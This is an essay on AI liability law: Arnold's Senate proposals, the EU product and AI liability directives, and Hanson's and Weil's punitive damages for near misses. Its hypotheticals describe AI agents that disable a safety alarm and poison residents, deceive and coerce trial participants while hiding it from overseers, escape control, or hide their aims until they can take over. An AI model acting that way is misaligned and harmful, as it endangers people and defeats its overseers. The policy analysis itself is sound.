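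One participant, Mackenzie Arnold, brought a detailed proposal. Arnold was head of strategy at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group that later became the Institute for Law & AI. In the five-page *Statement to the U.S. Senate* (2023), Arnold identified four weaknesses in existing law and made twelve recommendations to correct them.

Arnold's first proposal dealt with misuse. A criminal who attacks a city with the help of an AI model will owe damages, but probably has little money and has already decided to break the law. The developer is better placed to keep the model out of criminal hands, yet a court may hold that the crime broke the chain of causation. Arnold therefore wanted Congress to make developers, and some deployers, strictly liable for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and for attacks on critical infrastructure. Congress had set a precedent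 by creating strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. Nine days before Arnold's proposal, President Biden had ordered agencies to evaluate models that could help non-experts make such weapons.

This rule would have helped the resident a great deal in the version of the waterworks story with a blackmailer. She would not have had to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer could not have escaped liability by blaming the blackmailer. She would still have had to connect the model to the attack, and Arnold did not specify how close the connection must be. The blackmailer might have used the model to find a flaw in the control system, or only to proofread the ransom note. A statute would need to distinguish these cases, define critical infrastructure, and specify which deployers it covered.

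Arnold suggested that Congress consider making developers strictly liable for malicious use of models whose weights have become public, whether through theft or by the developer's choice, or else create a duty to keep weights secure. But if developers were liable when their weights were stolen and not when they published them, they could avoid liability by publishing. To spare small and open projects, Congress could limit strict liability to the largest developers or offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions.

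Arnold was also concerned that when a model does something nobody predicted, a court may treat the resulting harm as unforeseeable and award nothing. To address this, Arnold proposed strict liability for harm that occurs when a model copies itself out of its developer's control, alters itself, multiplies or pursues goals of its own. The law would attribute the model's act to a responsible person or company, so a defendant could not plead that "the model did it". Arnold accepted that the systems of 2023 had not behaved in this way, but saw strong theoretical reasons to think that later ones might.

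The original waterworks accident shows how hard this category is to define. The water company chose the goal of spending less on chemicals, and the agent chose to silence the alarm to achieve it. Lawyers could argue at length about whether that is "self-directed goal-seeking", and if it isn't, the resident has to prove negligence or a defect. The summary attached to the online version, Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, omits strict liability from this recommendation. It recommends only that the law hold some responsible person or company liable when a model acts without human oversight. Congress could have satisfied that wording with a negligence rule.

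The third weakness was that, of the companies behind an AI product, victims tend to sue the one closest to the accident, which is often small and had little control over the model. Arnold recommended joint and several liability for harms involving AI systems in general, so that a victim could sue the developer instead.

Under joint and several liability, a developer could still pass the cost on to another company by contract. Suppose the 200 residents win $50 million and collect all of it from the developer. If the water company has agreed to indemnify the developer, or reimburse whatever it has to pay, the developer gets its $50 million back as long as the water company can afford it. Arnold expected the makers of the most desirable models to have enough bargaining power to insist on such clauses, and wanted Congress to limit them. Developers could still promise to cover their customers'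 losses, as Microsoft had done for copyright claims two months earlier. The online summary is softer on this point too, with only a request that Congress "consider some limitations".

Arnold also proposed that Congress declare AI systems to be products. Most product liability law is state law, but a clear federal answer might encourage states to settle the question quickly. Courts would then focus on what level of safety was technically feasible, and a claimant could sue every company in the supply chain. Arnold conceded that product liability deals poorly with defects that emerge after a system is in use or has been altered.

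The last weakness was that federal law might block existing claims. If Congress passed a safety statute, a developer could argue that it preempted, or displaced, state law, and that a company that complied with the federal rules owed the resident nothing. Arnold therefore wanted every federal AI statute to contain a savings clause, a provision Congress often includes to leave state-law claims intact. Arnold also wanted Congress to confirm that Section 230 does not protect generative AI, because a model creates new content instead of hosting what others have written. Both requests would have preserved existing claims without creating new ones, so a senator who disliked strict liability could have supported them.

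Arnold's scheme was specific about the harms that matter most, but it did not solve the problem Shavell described. Arnold observed that criminals and small deployers often cannot pay for the harm they cause, which was a reason to hold developers liable too, since they have more assets. In the worst cases, developers cannot pay either, but Arnold did not propose compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets or punitive damages for near misses.

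Besides damages, Arnold proposed that Congress impose heavier duties in advance for harms that are difficult to control or reverse, such as uncontrolled model behaviour or the disruption of complex financial systems. For harms that a company can contain, the law would reward quick detection and repair. Developers would have to test for dangerous and unexpected capabilities, build safeguards that users cannot easily remove, monitor models after release, and fix or withdraw any that posed a continuing risk. An agency would update the testing and safeguard duties as methods improved. These duties apply to a company whatever its assets, which partly answers Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability for judgment-proof developers. However, regulators would have to know which tests to require.

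### The roadmap of May 2024

By early 2024 the proposals had reached the following points.

| Proposal | Rule it offered | Harms it covered | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, April 2023 | Strict liability for developers; joint and several with authorised deployers | All harms from general-purpose or critical systems | Policy brief |
| NTIA, April 2023 | No new rule; more work on existing ones | AI harms in general | Agency report, March 2024 |
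| Muehlhauser, April 2023 | Clearer liability, standard not stated | Concrete physical and financial harms | Personal list of policy ideas |
| Center for AI Safety, June 2023 | Better liability frameworks, standard not stated | Present and future harms | One-page list |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Private right to sue, standard not stated | Privacy, civil rights and other recognised harms | Outline for a bill |
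| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | Accountability for foreseeable, preventable harm | Harms from frontier models | Paper released before Bletchley |
| Arnold, November 2023 | Strict liability for listed harms; joint and several liability generally | Weapons, infrastructure attacks, self-directed models; other AI harms under ordinary rules | Statement to the Senate forum |

Arnold's scheme had the clearest route into legislation. The forums were not committee hearings and could not produce a bill, but Schumer's group intended to use them to develop a plan for the committees that could. The official account of the November session includes none of Arnold's twelve recommendations. It does record participants' view that opaque algorithms, layers of developers and deployers, and a lack of legal clarity might make it hard to assign liability.

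The senators had also separated liability from catastrophe by holding a different forum on catastrophic risk, on 6 December, with different guests, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an Anthropic co-founder and OpenAI's head of preparedness. According to the official summary, the guests disagreed widely about how serious the danger was but agreed that it needed more research. The summary does not mention liability. The senators therefore heard about lawsuits mainly in connection with privacy, and about disasters mainly in connection with research and testing. The president of the Future of Life Institute had also attended a forum, so access was not the advocates' main obstacle, but that forum was about supporting American innovation.

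The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its AI policy roadmap on 15 May 2024. The group acknowledged that the speed of technical change and the varying autonomy of AI products made it difficult to assign liability. It encouraged committees to "consider whether there is a need" for additional standards, or for more clarity about existing ones, to hold developers and deployers accountable when they harm consumers. Committees might also consider how to hold users accountable and how to enforce any such standards. The senators did not choose between negligence and strict liability, or ask any committee to draft a liability bill.

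The senators were more definite on other subjects. In the same section of the roadmap, they supported a strong, comprehensive federal data privacy law and named the issues it should address. Elsewhere they wanted federal spending on civilian AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year, and endorsed several bills by number. They described the roadmap as a list of areas of consensus, and Arnold had given them twelve ideas six months earlier, so the weak wording on liability probably reflects a lack of agreement more than a lack of ideas.

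The senators' caution extended beyond liability. The privacy professionals' association IAPP found few calls for explicit restrictions of any kind in the 31 pages (*U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*). Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected largely critical reactions, although some in industry, including IBM's chief executive, praised the plan. The senators encouraged companies to test the most dangerous systems in detail and not to release models that fell short of industry standards, but they left open who would pay if a company released one anyway.

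## Did the European Union fill the gap with its own liability rules?

The European Parliament asked for new liability rules for robots in February 2017, more than six years before the American senators held their forums. It could not pass such rules alone, because in the European Union the Commission drafts legislation, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then negotiate and adopt it. Parliament can formally ask the Commission for a proposal, and it did so twice on this subject.

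### Robots, drones and electronic persons

The European Parliament made the first request for liability rules in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). It thought legislators should begin with civil liability, given the stage the technology had reached. It worried that if a robot learned from experience, a victim might be unable to trace the harm to a particular human mistake. It asked the Commission to study compulsory insurance, like car insurance, with a fund to pay for accidents that no policy covered. Makers and owners who paid into a fund might get limited liability in return. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" that paid for damage themselves.

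The members defined a smart robot as having at least some physical form. The insurance industry objected at once. EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017) reports that Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, called a blanket compulsory scheme for robot producers concerning.

The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose sixteen independent experts published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). They rejected electronic personhood for a reason close to Shavell's. A robot can pay damages only from money someone gives it, so that amount would in effect cap liability. The experts preferred strict liability for the operator, whom they defined as the person who controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from its use. If a company keeps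 updating the system in the background and has more control than the user, they thought that company should pay.

The experts would have applied strict liability to technology that can typically cause significant harm, comparable to the dangers already subject to it. For the time being, they had mainly vehicles, drones and delivery robots in mind, which are objects of a certain weight that move at a certain speed among the public. The agent in the waterworks accident is not a physical object, but the poisoning of 200 residents would seem to satisfy the general principle.

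The group was cautious about insurance. It thought compulsory insurance was most suitable where the harm could be severe and the operator was unlikely to be able to pay. But insurers may refuse to cover a new risk with no history of claims, and if no one sold the required policy, the requirement would in effect ban the technology. Capping liability might persuade insurers to offer cover. In a footnote, the experts warned that catastrophic losses may not be fully insurable and may require a partnership between the state and private insurers.

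### The caps of 2020

Parliament made its second request on 20 October 2020, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. This time it attached a complete draft law, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). On paper, the draft included strict liability and compulsory insurance, two of the rules that advocates of liability for catastrophes most wanted.

The Commission would have kept a list of high-risk AI systems and reviewed it at least every six months. Operators of listed systems would have been strictly liable for any death, injury or property damage the systems caused, and for serious intangible harm that led to a provable economic loss. They could not have pleaded that the system had acted on its own, and their only defence would have been force majeure, an overwhelming outside event. If a system had several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable,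 and would have divided the cost according to how much control each had. All operators of listed systems would have needed insurance.

If the Commission had listed AI agents that run waterworks, the resident could have sued the water company without proving carelessness. The developer might also have counted as an operator, because it continuously supplied and updated the model. Under the draft, however, the separate rules on defective products governed a developer's liability wherever they applied, and in 2020 it was unclear whether they covered software.

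The draft also capped an operator's compensation at €2 million for death and injury, and €1 million for property damage and economic loss. Each cap covered all the victims of a single operation of a system, so if their claims exceeded it, every payment would have shrunk in proportion. The 200 residents in the earlier example, whose losses averaged $250,000, would have received an average of €10,000 each. In a disaster that killed 100,000 people, the average would have been €20 per death.

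A cap also weakens the incentive to take care, just as a shortage of assets does. If the law limits the payment to *K*, and *K* is below the injurer's assets, *K* replaces those assets in Shavell's formula, and even a very rich injurer minimises only *x* + *pK*. For the developer with $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the expected payment for deaths and injuries would have fallen from $1 million to €200.

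Compulsory insurance would not have helped with this, because the policies had to cover only the capped amounts. It would have guaranteed that the €2 million was available, but an insurer with so little at stake has no reason to inspect a developer's safety work. Parliament wanted premiums low enough not to obstruct research, and explained that the cap was low because it applied to one operation of one system, not to a whole line of faulty products. That reasoning makes sense for a delivery robot that runs someone over, but much less sense for a model that can injure thousands of people in one operation.

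The drafters recognized that damage from an accident might exceed the caps. They encouraged national governments to set up temporary compensation funds for such exceptional cases. They did not settle who would pay into these funds, and a fund makes developers more careful only if riskier developers have to contribute more. Victims could also have brought claims that were not subject to the new caps, for example under product liability or environmental law.

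Systems not on the list would have stayed under a fault rule, with the operator presumed at fault until it proved otherwise. National law would have set the damages for these, so the European caps would not have applied. A careless operator of an unlisted system could therefore have owed far more after a large accident than the operator of a listed one.

### Two proposals in September 2022

On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed two directives on liability. A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law. Neither proposal included compulsory insurance, and the one specific to AI did not include strict liability.

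That proposal, the AI Liability Directive, kept the member states' fault rules but made fault easier to prove. The European Commission's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2022) explains that complex and opaque systems could make it very expensive for victims to find out who was responsible. The Commission therefore relied on rebuttable presumptions, under which a court accepts a fact as true unless the defendant disproves it. It called this the "least interventionist tool" available. It decided against a general reversal of the burden of proof, which would have required every defendant to prove it was not at fault, because that might hamper innovation.

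If the resident could show that her claim was plausible, and had tried to get the evidence from the developer herself, a court could have ordered the developer to disclose records about a high-risk system. If the developer refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care. Once she had established a breach of a rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent, the court would generally have presumed that the breach caused the agent's behaviour. She would still have had to prove that the behaviour made her ill. This would have reduced the secrecy problem that Kierans and colleagues describe, but a developer that had followed every rule would not have had to compensate her.

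The second proposal replaced the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, which was designed for physical goods, and extended its rules to software. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that the final version covers stand-alone software, software supplied as an online service, and AI systems. Its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). This settles for Europe whether product liability applies to software and AI, which American courts are still deciding case by case.

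| | AI Liability Directive | New Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must establish | Fault, damage and a causal link | A defect, damage and a causal link |
| Who can claim | People and companies | People only |
| Losses covered | Any loss that national law recognises | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |
| Help with proof | Disclosure for high-risk systems; presumptions about breach and causation | Disclosure; presumptions about defect and causation |
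| Insurance | Left for a later review | Not required |
| Outcome | Withdrawn in 2025 | Adopted in October 2024 |

The Commission's aims were mainly commercial. It cited a survey in which 43 per cent of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as the most relevant external obstacle. Companies trading across the Union faced 27 sets of national rules, and the Commission estimated that its directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the AI market. It said it might return to strict liability, which Parliament had requested, and to compulsory insurance in a second stage, after seeing how the first one worked.

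### The agreement of December 2023

The product proposal moved quickly. In October 2023, about three weeks before the Bletchley summit, two committees of Parliament adopted their joint report, the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2023). On 14 December 2023, less than a week after the political agreement on the AI Act, negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the product directive. The Council of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) put the final compromise text to national governments' representatives for confirmation, and Parliament approved the text in March 2024.

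The European Union therefore did deal with liability for AI in 2023. Its negotiators agreed on a binding law under which a developer can owe damages without having been careless, which went further than anything the American senators had endorsed. The law is easy to overlook in a list of that year's AI policies because it covers defective products in general, from medicines and toasters to AI.

The law became the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under it, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The resident could again rely on the silenced alarm. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the court would presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she showed they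 were likely. The developer could then try to rebut the presumption.

If both the developer and the water company's equipment supplier had sold defective products, she could recover full compensation from either one. A criminal's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm. In the version with the blackmailer, she would have to persuade the court that the model's weak safeguards against misuse were a defect, a question courts have not yet decided.

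### Whose losses, and which defences

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death and bodily injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data, unless the victim used the data for any professional purpose. It does not cover purely financial loss on its own. The resident's medical bills and lost wages qualify, but the water company's lost revenue and the town's cost of bringing in clean water do not.

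These limits matter a great deal in a large disaster. If an AI agent shut down a country's payment system for a month, most of the damage would be lost business, and the directive would cover very little of it. After an engineered pandemic, the directive would in principle cover injuries, but not losses from closed factories or public spending on hospitals.

A manufacturer also has several defences. It can show that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so a model stolen from an American laboratory before its release is probably outside the directive. It can show that the defect probably did not exist at release, although this defence fails if the defect came from software, updates or missing security patches within its control. Compliance with a legal requirement is a defence only if the requirement caused the defect. Free and open-source software supplied outside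 a commercial activity is exempt.

The development risk defence is the most important one for frontier models. A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either at release or while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. The experts of 2019 had wanted to remove this defence where unforeseen developments were predictable, which largely describes frontier models. The legislators kept it, though member states can exclude it under certain conditions. A developer could argue that no known test would have revealed the tendency that led to a disaster. Public warnings about extinction might not defeat that argument, because the defence concerns whether anyone could have discovered the particular defect. The defence therefore helps developers most in the situation that most worries catastrophe researchers, when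 a model does something that nobody knew how to detect.

### Why the directive does little about catastrophe

The product rules aim to compensate people for injury or damage to their property, according to the EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022). They suit a faulty heater or a car with bad brakes, where the maker can usually pay for the harm. Nuclear accidents, a well-known source of catastrophe, fall outside the directive wherever an international convention already governs liability for them. Those conventions have their own rules on insurance and on who must pay, but there is no equivalent convention for AI.

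The directive has no cap on liability, which in one respect makes it better suited to large accidents than Parliament's 2020 draft. The 1985 law let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million European currency units, the forerunner of the euro. Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive forbids such caps, so a developer can be liable to the injured for the full amount of the losses the directive covers.

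In practice, the developer's assets would still limit how much it could pay. The directive does not require manufacturers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital, and it does not provide for punitive damages. The closest it comes to addressing the judgment-proof problem is a clause that lets, but does not require, member states use compensation schemes for victims whose manufacturer is insolvent, preferably without public money. A developer with $10 billion would have the same $1 million expected payment for a trillion-dollar catastrophe as before, or less if some of the losses did not qualify for compensation.

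The law will also arrive late. It came into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to the EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so a model released in October 2026 falls under the old rules. Member states have been preparing for some time, and Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company, because directives bind only governments until national law puts them into effect.

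### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The other proposal never got that far. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) reported that academics and interested parties questioned whether it would be effective, whether it fitted the AI Act, and whether it would discourage innovation. Legislators delayed the negotiations while they finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission's staff circulated *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (European Commission, 2024), a version of the proposal adapted to the AI Act's final text.

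On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the proposal, called the decision a strategic mistake. He argued that it would leave companies with legal uncertainty and differing national rules, and would benefit large technology firms. Other members disagreed. Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the internal market committee's opinion, had already described the directive as premature and unnecessary because the new product rules and the AI Act had not yet taken effect. Some critics suspected American pressure, because the announcement came on the day Vice President Vance attacked European technology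 regulation at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the aim was to make Europe more competitive.

Voss was right about the patchwork, since a business that loses money because of a defective AI system has no claim under the product directive and has to rely on contract or on the fault rules of whichever country's law applies. The withdrawal changed less for catastrophes, because making claims easier to prove does not increase what a developer can pay. The more serious loss was probably the planned second stage, a review of strict liability and compulsory insurance that would have come five years after the withdrawn directive took effect. In July 2025 the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk systems in a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. Parliament had asked for the same thing nearly five years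 earlier.

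## How would punitive damages for near misses work?

Neither the new European directive nor Arnold's scheme would have made the developer in the trillion-dollar example bear the $99 million of expected harm that its $10 billion of assets could not cover. In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson published a short proposal for charging developers for such harm, and Gabriel Weil set out a fuller one in a law paper he first circulated in January 2024.

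Both proposals start from the fact that nobody can collect damages after a large enough disaster. But the faults that could cause a disaster will probably cause smaller accidents too, and a developer can pay for those. A court would add a large punitive sum to the damages for a small accident if the same fault could easily have led to a catastrophe. Developers that expected such awards would have a reason to fix such faults in advance, so the scheme could in principle work without anyone paying one.

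In a milder version of the waterworks accident, the water company notices within hours that its agent has cut the disinfectant and switched off the alarm, and 40 residents fall ill instead of 200. Compensatory damages would cover only their losses of $10 million, but Hanson and Weil would also charge the developer for the much worse harm that such an agent might have done.

### Hanson's formula

Hanson had in mind a scenario that AI researchers nickname "foom", in which an AI system tasked with improving itself finds a huge improvement that nobody else knows about. It quickly becomes far more capable, its values change, and its owners notice nothing alarming until it can resist them. Hanson thought this less likely than some people did, but he wanted a policy worth having whether the danger was large or small.

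Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, pointed out how many things have to go wrong together in this story. For every disaster, he argued, there should be many episodes in which most of them go wrong and one does not. The AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control without being capable enough to do existential damage. He proposed strict liability for such episodes, with damages that rise as the episode gets closer to the disaster:

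D = (M + H) × F^N

*D* is the total the developer owes and *H* is the harm the victims suffered. *M* is a fixed sum greater than zero and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. Hanson left the values of both open to negotiation. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
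- its owner was negligent in monitoring it
- its values had changed greatly
- it was fighting its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner.

The waterworks accident could meet four of the eight conditions. The AI was an agent, it ran on a general-purpose model, and a jury might find that switching off the alarm was deception and that nobody had monitored the agent properly. If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, the developer would then owe $11 million × 16, or $176 million. It would owe $11 million if none of the conditions were met and about $2.8 billion if all eight were.

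The fixed sum, *M*, matters when an alarming episode does very little damage. Suppose an agent copies itself onto a stranger's server, does $10,000 of damage and meets six conditions. The developer would owe about $65 million with *M*, compared with $640,000 without it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for predicting that advanced AI will kill everyone, thought the scheme could help if governments enforced it worldwide. Hanson had told Weil that the formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries. On the podcast AXRP (2024), Weil told Filan he doubted it would do so by much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. The agent at the waterworks may have switched off the alarm to deceive the staff, or only because the alarm interfered with saving money. If the jury chooses the second explanation, *N* falls to three and the bill halves to $88 million. The condition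 about negligent monitoring also brings back the argument about reasonable care that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

Weil also objected that the formula gives every condition the same weight. Nearly all frontier models can do a wide range of tasks, and a model that fights its owner for control is much more alarming, but each condition doubles the damages. In his view, what matters is how much harm the developer risked, and the number of conditions met is only loosely related to that.

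### Weil's framework

Weil would have the jury estimate that risk directly. The abstract of his paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), lists changes to US law that this would require. Courts would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that strict liability applied. They would also take a broad view of which harms were foreseeable, and allow punitive damages against developers even if they had not acted with malice or recklessness.

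Weil also wants to change how the law values death. In almost every US state, nobody can recover damages for what the dead person lost by dying. The estate can sue for hospital bills and for pain before death, and close relatives can sue for their own losses. A quick and painless extinction would leave no bills, no pain and no relatives, so read literally, the rule would set damages at zero. He doubts that any judge would apply it so literally, but he thinks it would lead juries to undervalue disasters whose main harm is death.

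Dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness is the largest of these changes. Weil defends it with an argument that the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made about ordinary accidents. If only one victim in four sues, a company that pays each successful claimant her exact loss pays for only a quarter of the harm it does, so it should pay each of them four times her loss. This reasoning applies whether or not the company was malicious. Weil extends it to harms that nobody could sue over. He admits that courts never adopted the original version, perhaps because many lawyers see punitive damages mainly as a way to express society's disapproval.

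Weil gives his own formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

*S* is the punitive award to one plaintiff. *N* is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that would be too large to compensate, which is not what *N* means in Hanson's formula. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct. *EP* and *EA* are elasticities, which measure how far preventing a small harm also prevents the large one. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *EP* is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 per cent, *EP* is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

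Suppose one model causes two accidents, each with $10 million of losses. As an agent, it silences an alarm at a waterworks, and as a chatbot, it gives people a recipe that poisons them. The model also carries $100 million of expected catastrophic harm. Precautions against silenced alarms would reduce that risk in proportion to the accidents they prevent, an elasticity of 1, while precautions against bad recipes would hardly reduce it, with an elasticity of 0.2. Because the losses are equal, each accident starts with $50 million in punitive damages, which is then multiplied by its elasticity divided by the average of 0.6. The residents served by the waterworks therefore share about $83 million and the poisoning victims about $17 million. The total is still $100 million, but the developer pays more for the accident whose prevention would do more to reduce the catastrophic risk.

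*CT* is ambiguous, and different readings can produce very different awards. Weil defines it as expected harm, which should account for the chance that no accident happens. If the waterworks accident had a 1 in 100 chance and would cost $10 million, *CT* is $100,000. With *N* at $100 million, the residents' punitive damages come to $10 billion. But in the same post Weil suggests that *CT* can be estimated from the harm the system has actually done, because its developer would withdraw it after the accident. That makes *CT* $10 million and reduces the award to $100 million.

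In Weil's best-known example, from *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in all. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages.

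A $2 billion award matches a $2 billion risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the near miss had a 1 in 100 chance, the developer's expected payment would have been only $20 million. A court would therefore have to divide the award by the chance of the near miss, just as Polinsky and Shavell divide damages by the chance of a lawsuit.

### How common near misses have to be

The developer in the earlier example can pay up to $10 billion and has $99 million of unpriced harm. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, the award must be $9.9 billion to make up for that harm, which the developer can just about pay. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the award must be $99 billion, which it cannot pay.

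The safeguard from the earlier example shows the difference this makes. It costs $20 million and halves the chance of catastrophe. Assume that it doesn't change the chance of a near miss, and that juries set the award correctly in each case.

| Chance of a near miss | Award that closes the gap | What the developer can pay | Expected payment for near misses | Saving from the $20 million safeguard |
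|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.99 billion | All of it | $99 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 100 | $9.9 billion | All of it | $99 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $99 billion | $10 billion | $10 million | $0.5 million |

The developer buys the safeguard in the first two cases but not in the third. In that case, the safeguard would reduce the correct award from $99 billion to $49.5 billion, but either award would bankrupt the developer, so buying the safeguard saves it no more than it would have without the scheme.

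In Shavell's notation, the unpriced harm is *p*(*L* − *y*), where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *L* the loss and *y* the developer's assets. To make up for this harm, the award for a near miss has to be *p*(*L* − *y*)/*q*, where *q* is the chance of a near miss. The developer can pay that only if *q*/*p* is at least *L*/*y* − 1. For a $1 trillion catastrophe and a developer with $10 billion of assets, near misses have to be at least 99 times as likely as the catastrophe. If the developer has $500 billion, they have to be at least as likely as the catastrophe.

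Extinction risk is much harder to cover with punitive damages. Eight billion lives at $10 million each are worth $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. Weil's example is a system with a one in a million chance of causing extinction, which at that value is $80 billion of expected harm. A developer with $10 billion could not pay for it even if a near miss were certain. The scheme therefore works best for disasters some way short of extinction, even though Weil presents extinction as the clearest reason for it.

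Hanson's formula has a similar difficulty. With *F* at 2, the award for the waterworks accident would be $176 million, less than 2 per cent of the $9.9 billion needed to close the gap. With four conditions, *F* would have to be about 5.5 to reach $9.9 billion. Hanson hoped to avoid making policy depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, but legislators would need some estimate to choose between 2 and 5.5.

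### Catastrophes without warning

Some disasters may have no near misses. An AI system capable enough to take control, and aware that people will shut it down if it fails, has a reason to behave well until it can succeed. Hanson's argument that near misses must be common depends on the ingredients of a disaster often occurring separately. That is less plausible for a system that conceals its aims than for a careless or clumsy one, because the ability that lets it conceal them would also prevent small failures and their discovery.

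Weil accepts this objection. In *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), he writes that his mechanism would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. But he thinks warning shots are reasonably likely, because a system may have narrow goals and not hide what it does, like the one in the clinical trial, or may try to take control too early. He also told Filan that a particular system might have no near misses while a slightly different one would, and that a developer that cannot tell them apart in advance has to guard against both.

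Punitive damages can influence developers even if no near miss happens, because developers only need to expect one. But this means that the scheme depends on what developers believe. A company that thinks its model is safe expects neither a catastrophe nor a near miss, so it ignores both. Weil proposes requiring insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, also has to judge the risk.

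### Suppressed warning signs

A developer could also respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the danger behind them. For example, it could train its agents never to touch an alarm but not investigate why they had been willing to. Weil told Filan that this possibility worries him.

His formula partly addresses this problem. If the developer halves the chance of small accidents but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, *CT* halves and the punitive award for each remaining accident doubles. Expected punitive damages stay the same, so the developer saves only on ordinary compensation. In a discussion below *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil added that juries should put heavy weight on elasticity, so that the largest awards are for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

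But this answer works only if the developer can pay the doubled award. The developer with $10 billion faces an award of $9.9 billion when the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100. If it suppresses half of its near misses, the correct award rises to $19.8 billion, but it can pay only about half of that. Its expected payment falls from $99 million to $50 million, although the world is no safer. A developer rich enough to pay the full $19.8 billion would gain nothing by suppressing them.

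Larger awards would also give developers more reason to conceal accidents. A court can award damages only if victims learn that an AI system hurt them and the court learns how. Weil's scheme would therefore need something like the compulsory incident reports that Muehlhauser suggested, with penalties for hiding an accident.

### Juries and very small probabilities

A jury in one of these cases would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil suggests that experts begin with specific routes to disaster and test the model on each. Some tests would estimate the chance that the model could follow the route, and others would estimate the chance that it would follow the route if it could. If the first chance is 2 per cent and the second is 0.5 per cent, the combined chance is 1 in 10,000, and the expected harm from a $1 trillion disaster is $100 million. Adding up the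 expected harm from each route gives a minimum, since the experts will not have thought of every route.

The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer decided to train or release the model. The accident suggests that the model was less safe than its developer believed, but it also makes a disaster from that model less likely, because the developer will now withdraw it. Weil thinks that knowing about the accident could help the experts who test the model choose which routes to disaster to examine, but should not change their estimates of how likely each one was. The jury would rely on their testimony to pick a reasonable figure.

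Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects punitive damages for near misses to be erratic. He thinks that accidents closely related to a catastrophe may be hard to identify, that courts will estimate the connection in an ad hoc way, and that developers will learn little from the awards about which risks to reduce. Developers might reasonably decide to invest in good lawyers rather than safety research. Trout would prefer that the government charge developers a fee, based on a survey of experts, before each large training run.

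Weil first replies that every safety policy depends on an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. Regulators deciding how strict to be have to guess before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how one system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but a weaker one to Trout, who also wants an explicit estimate and would collect it from many experts at regular intervals instead of from two sides in a lawsuit.

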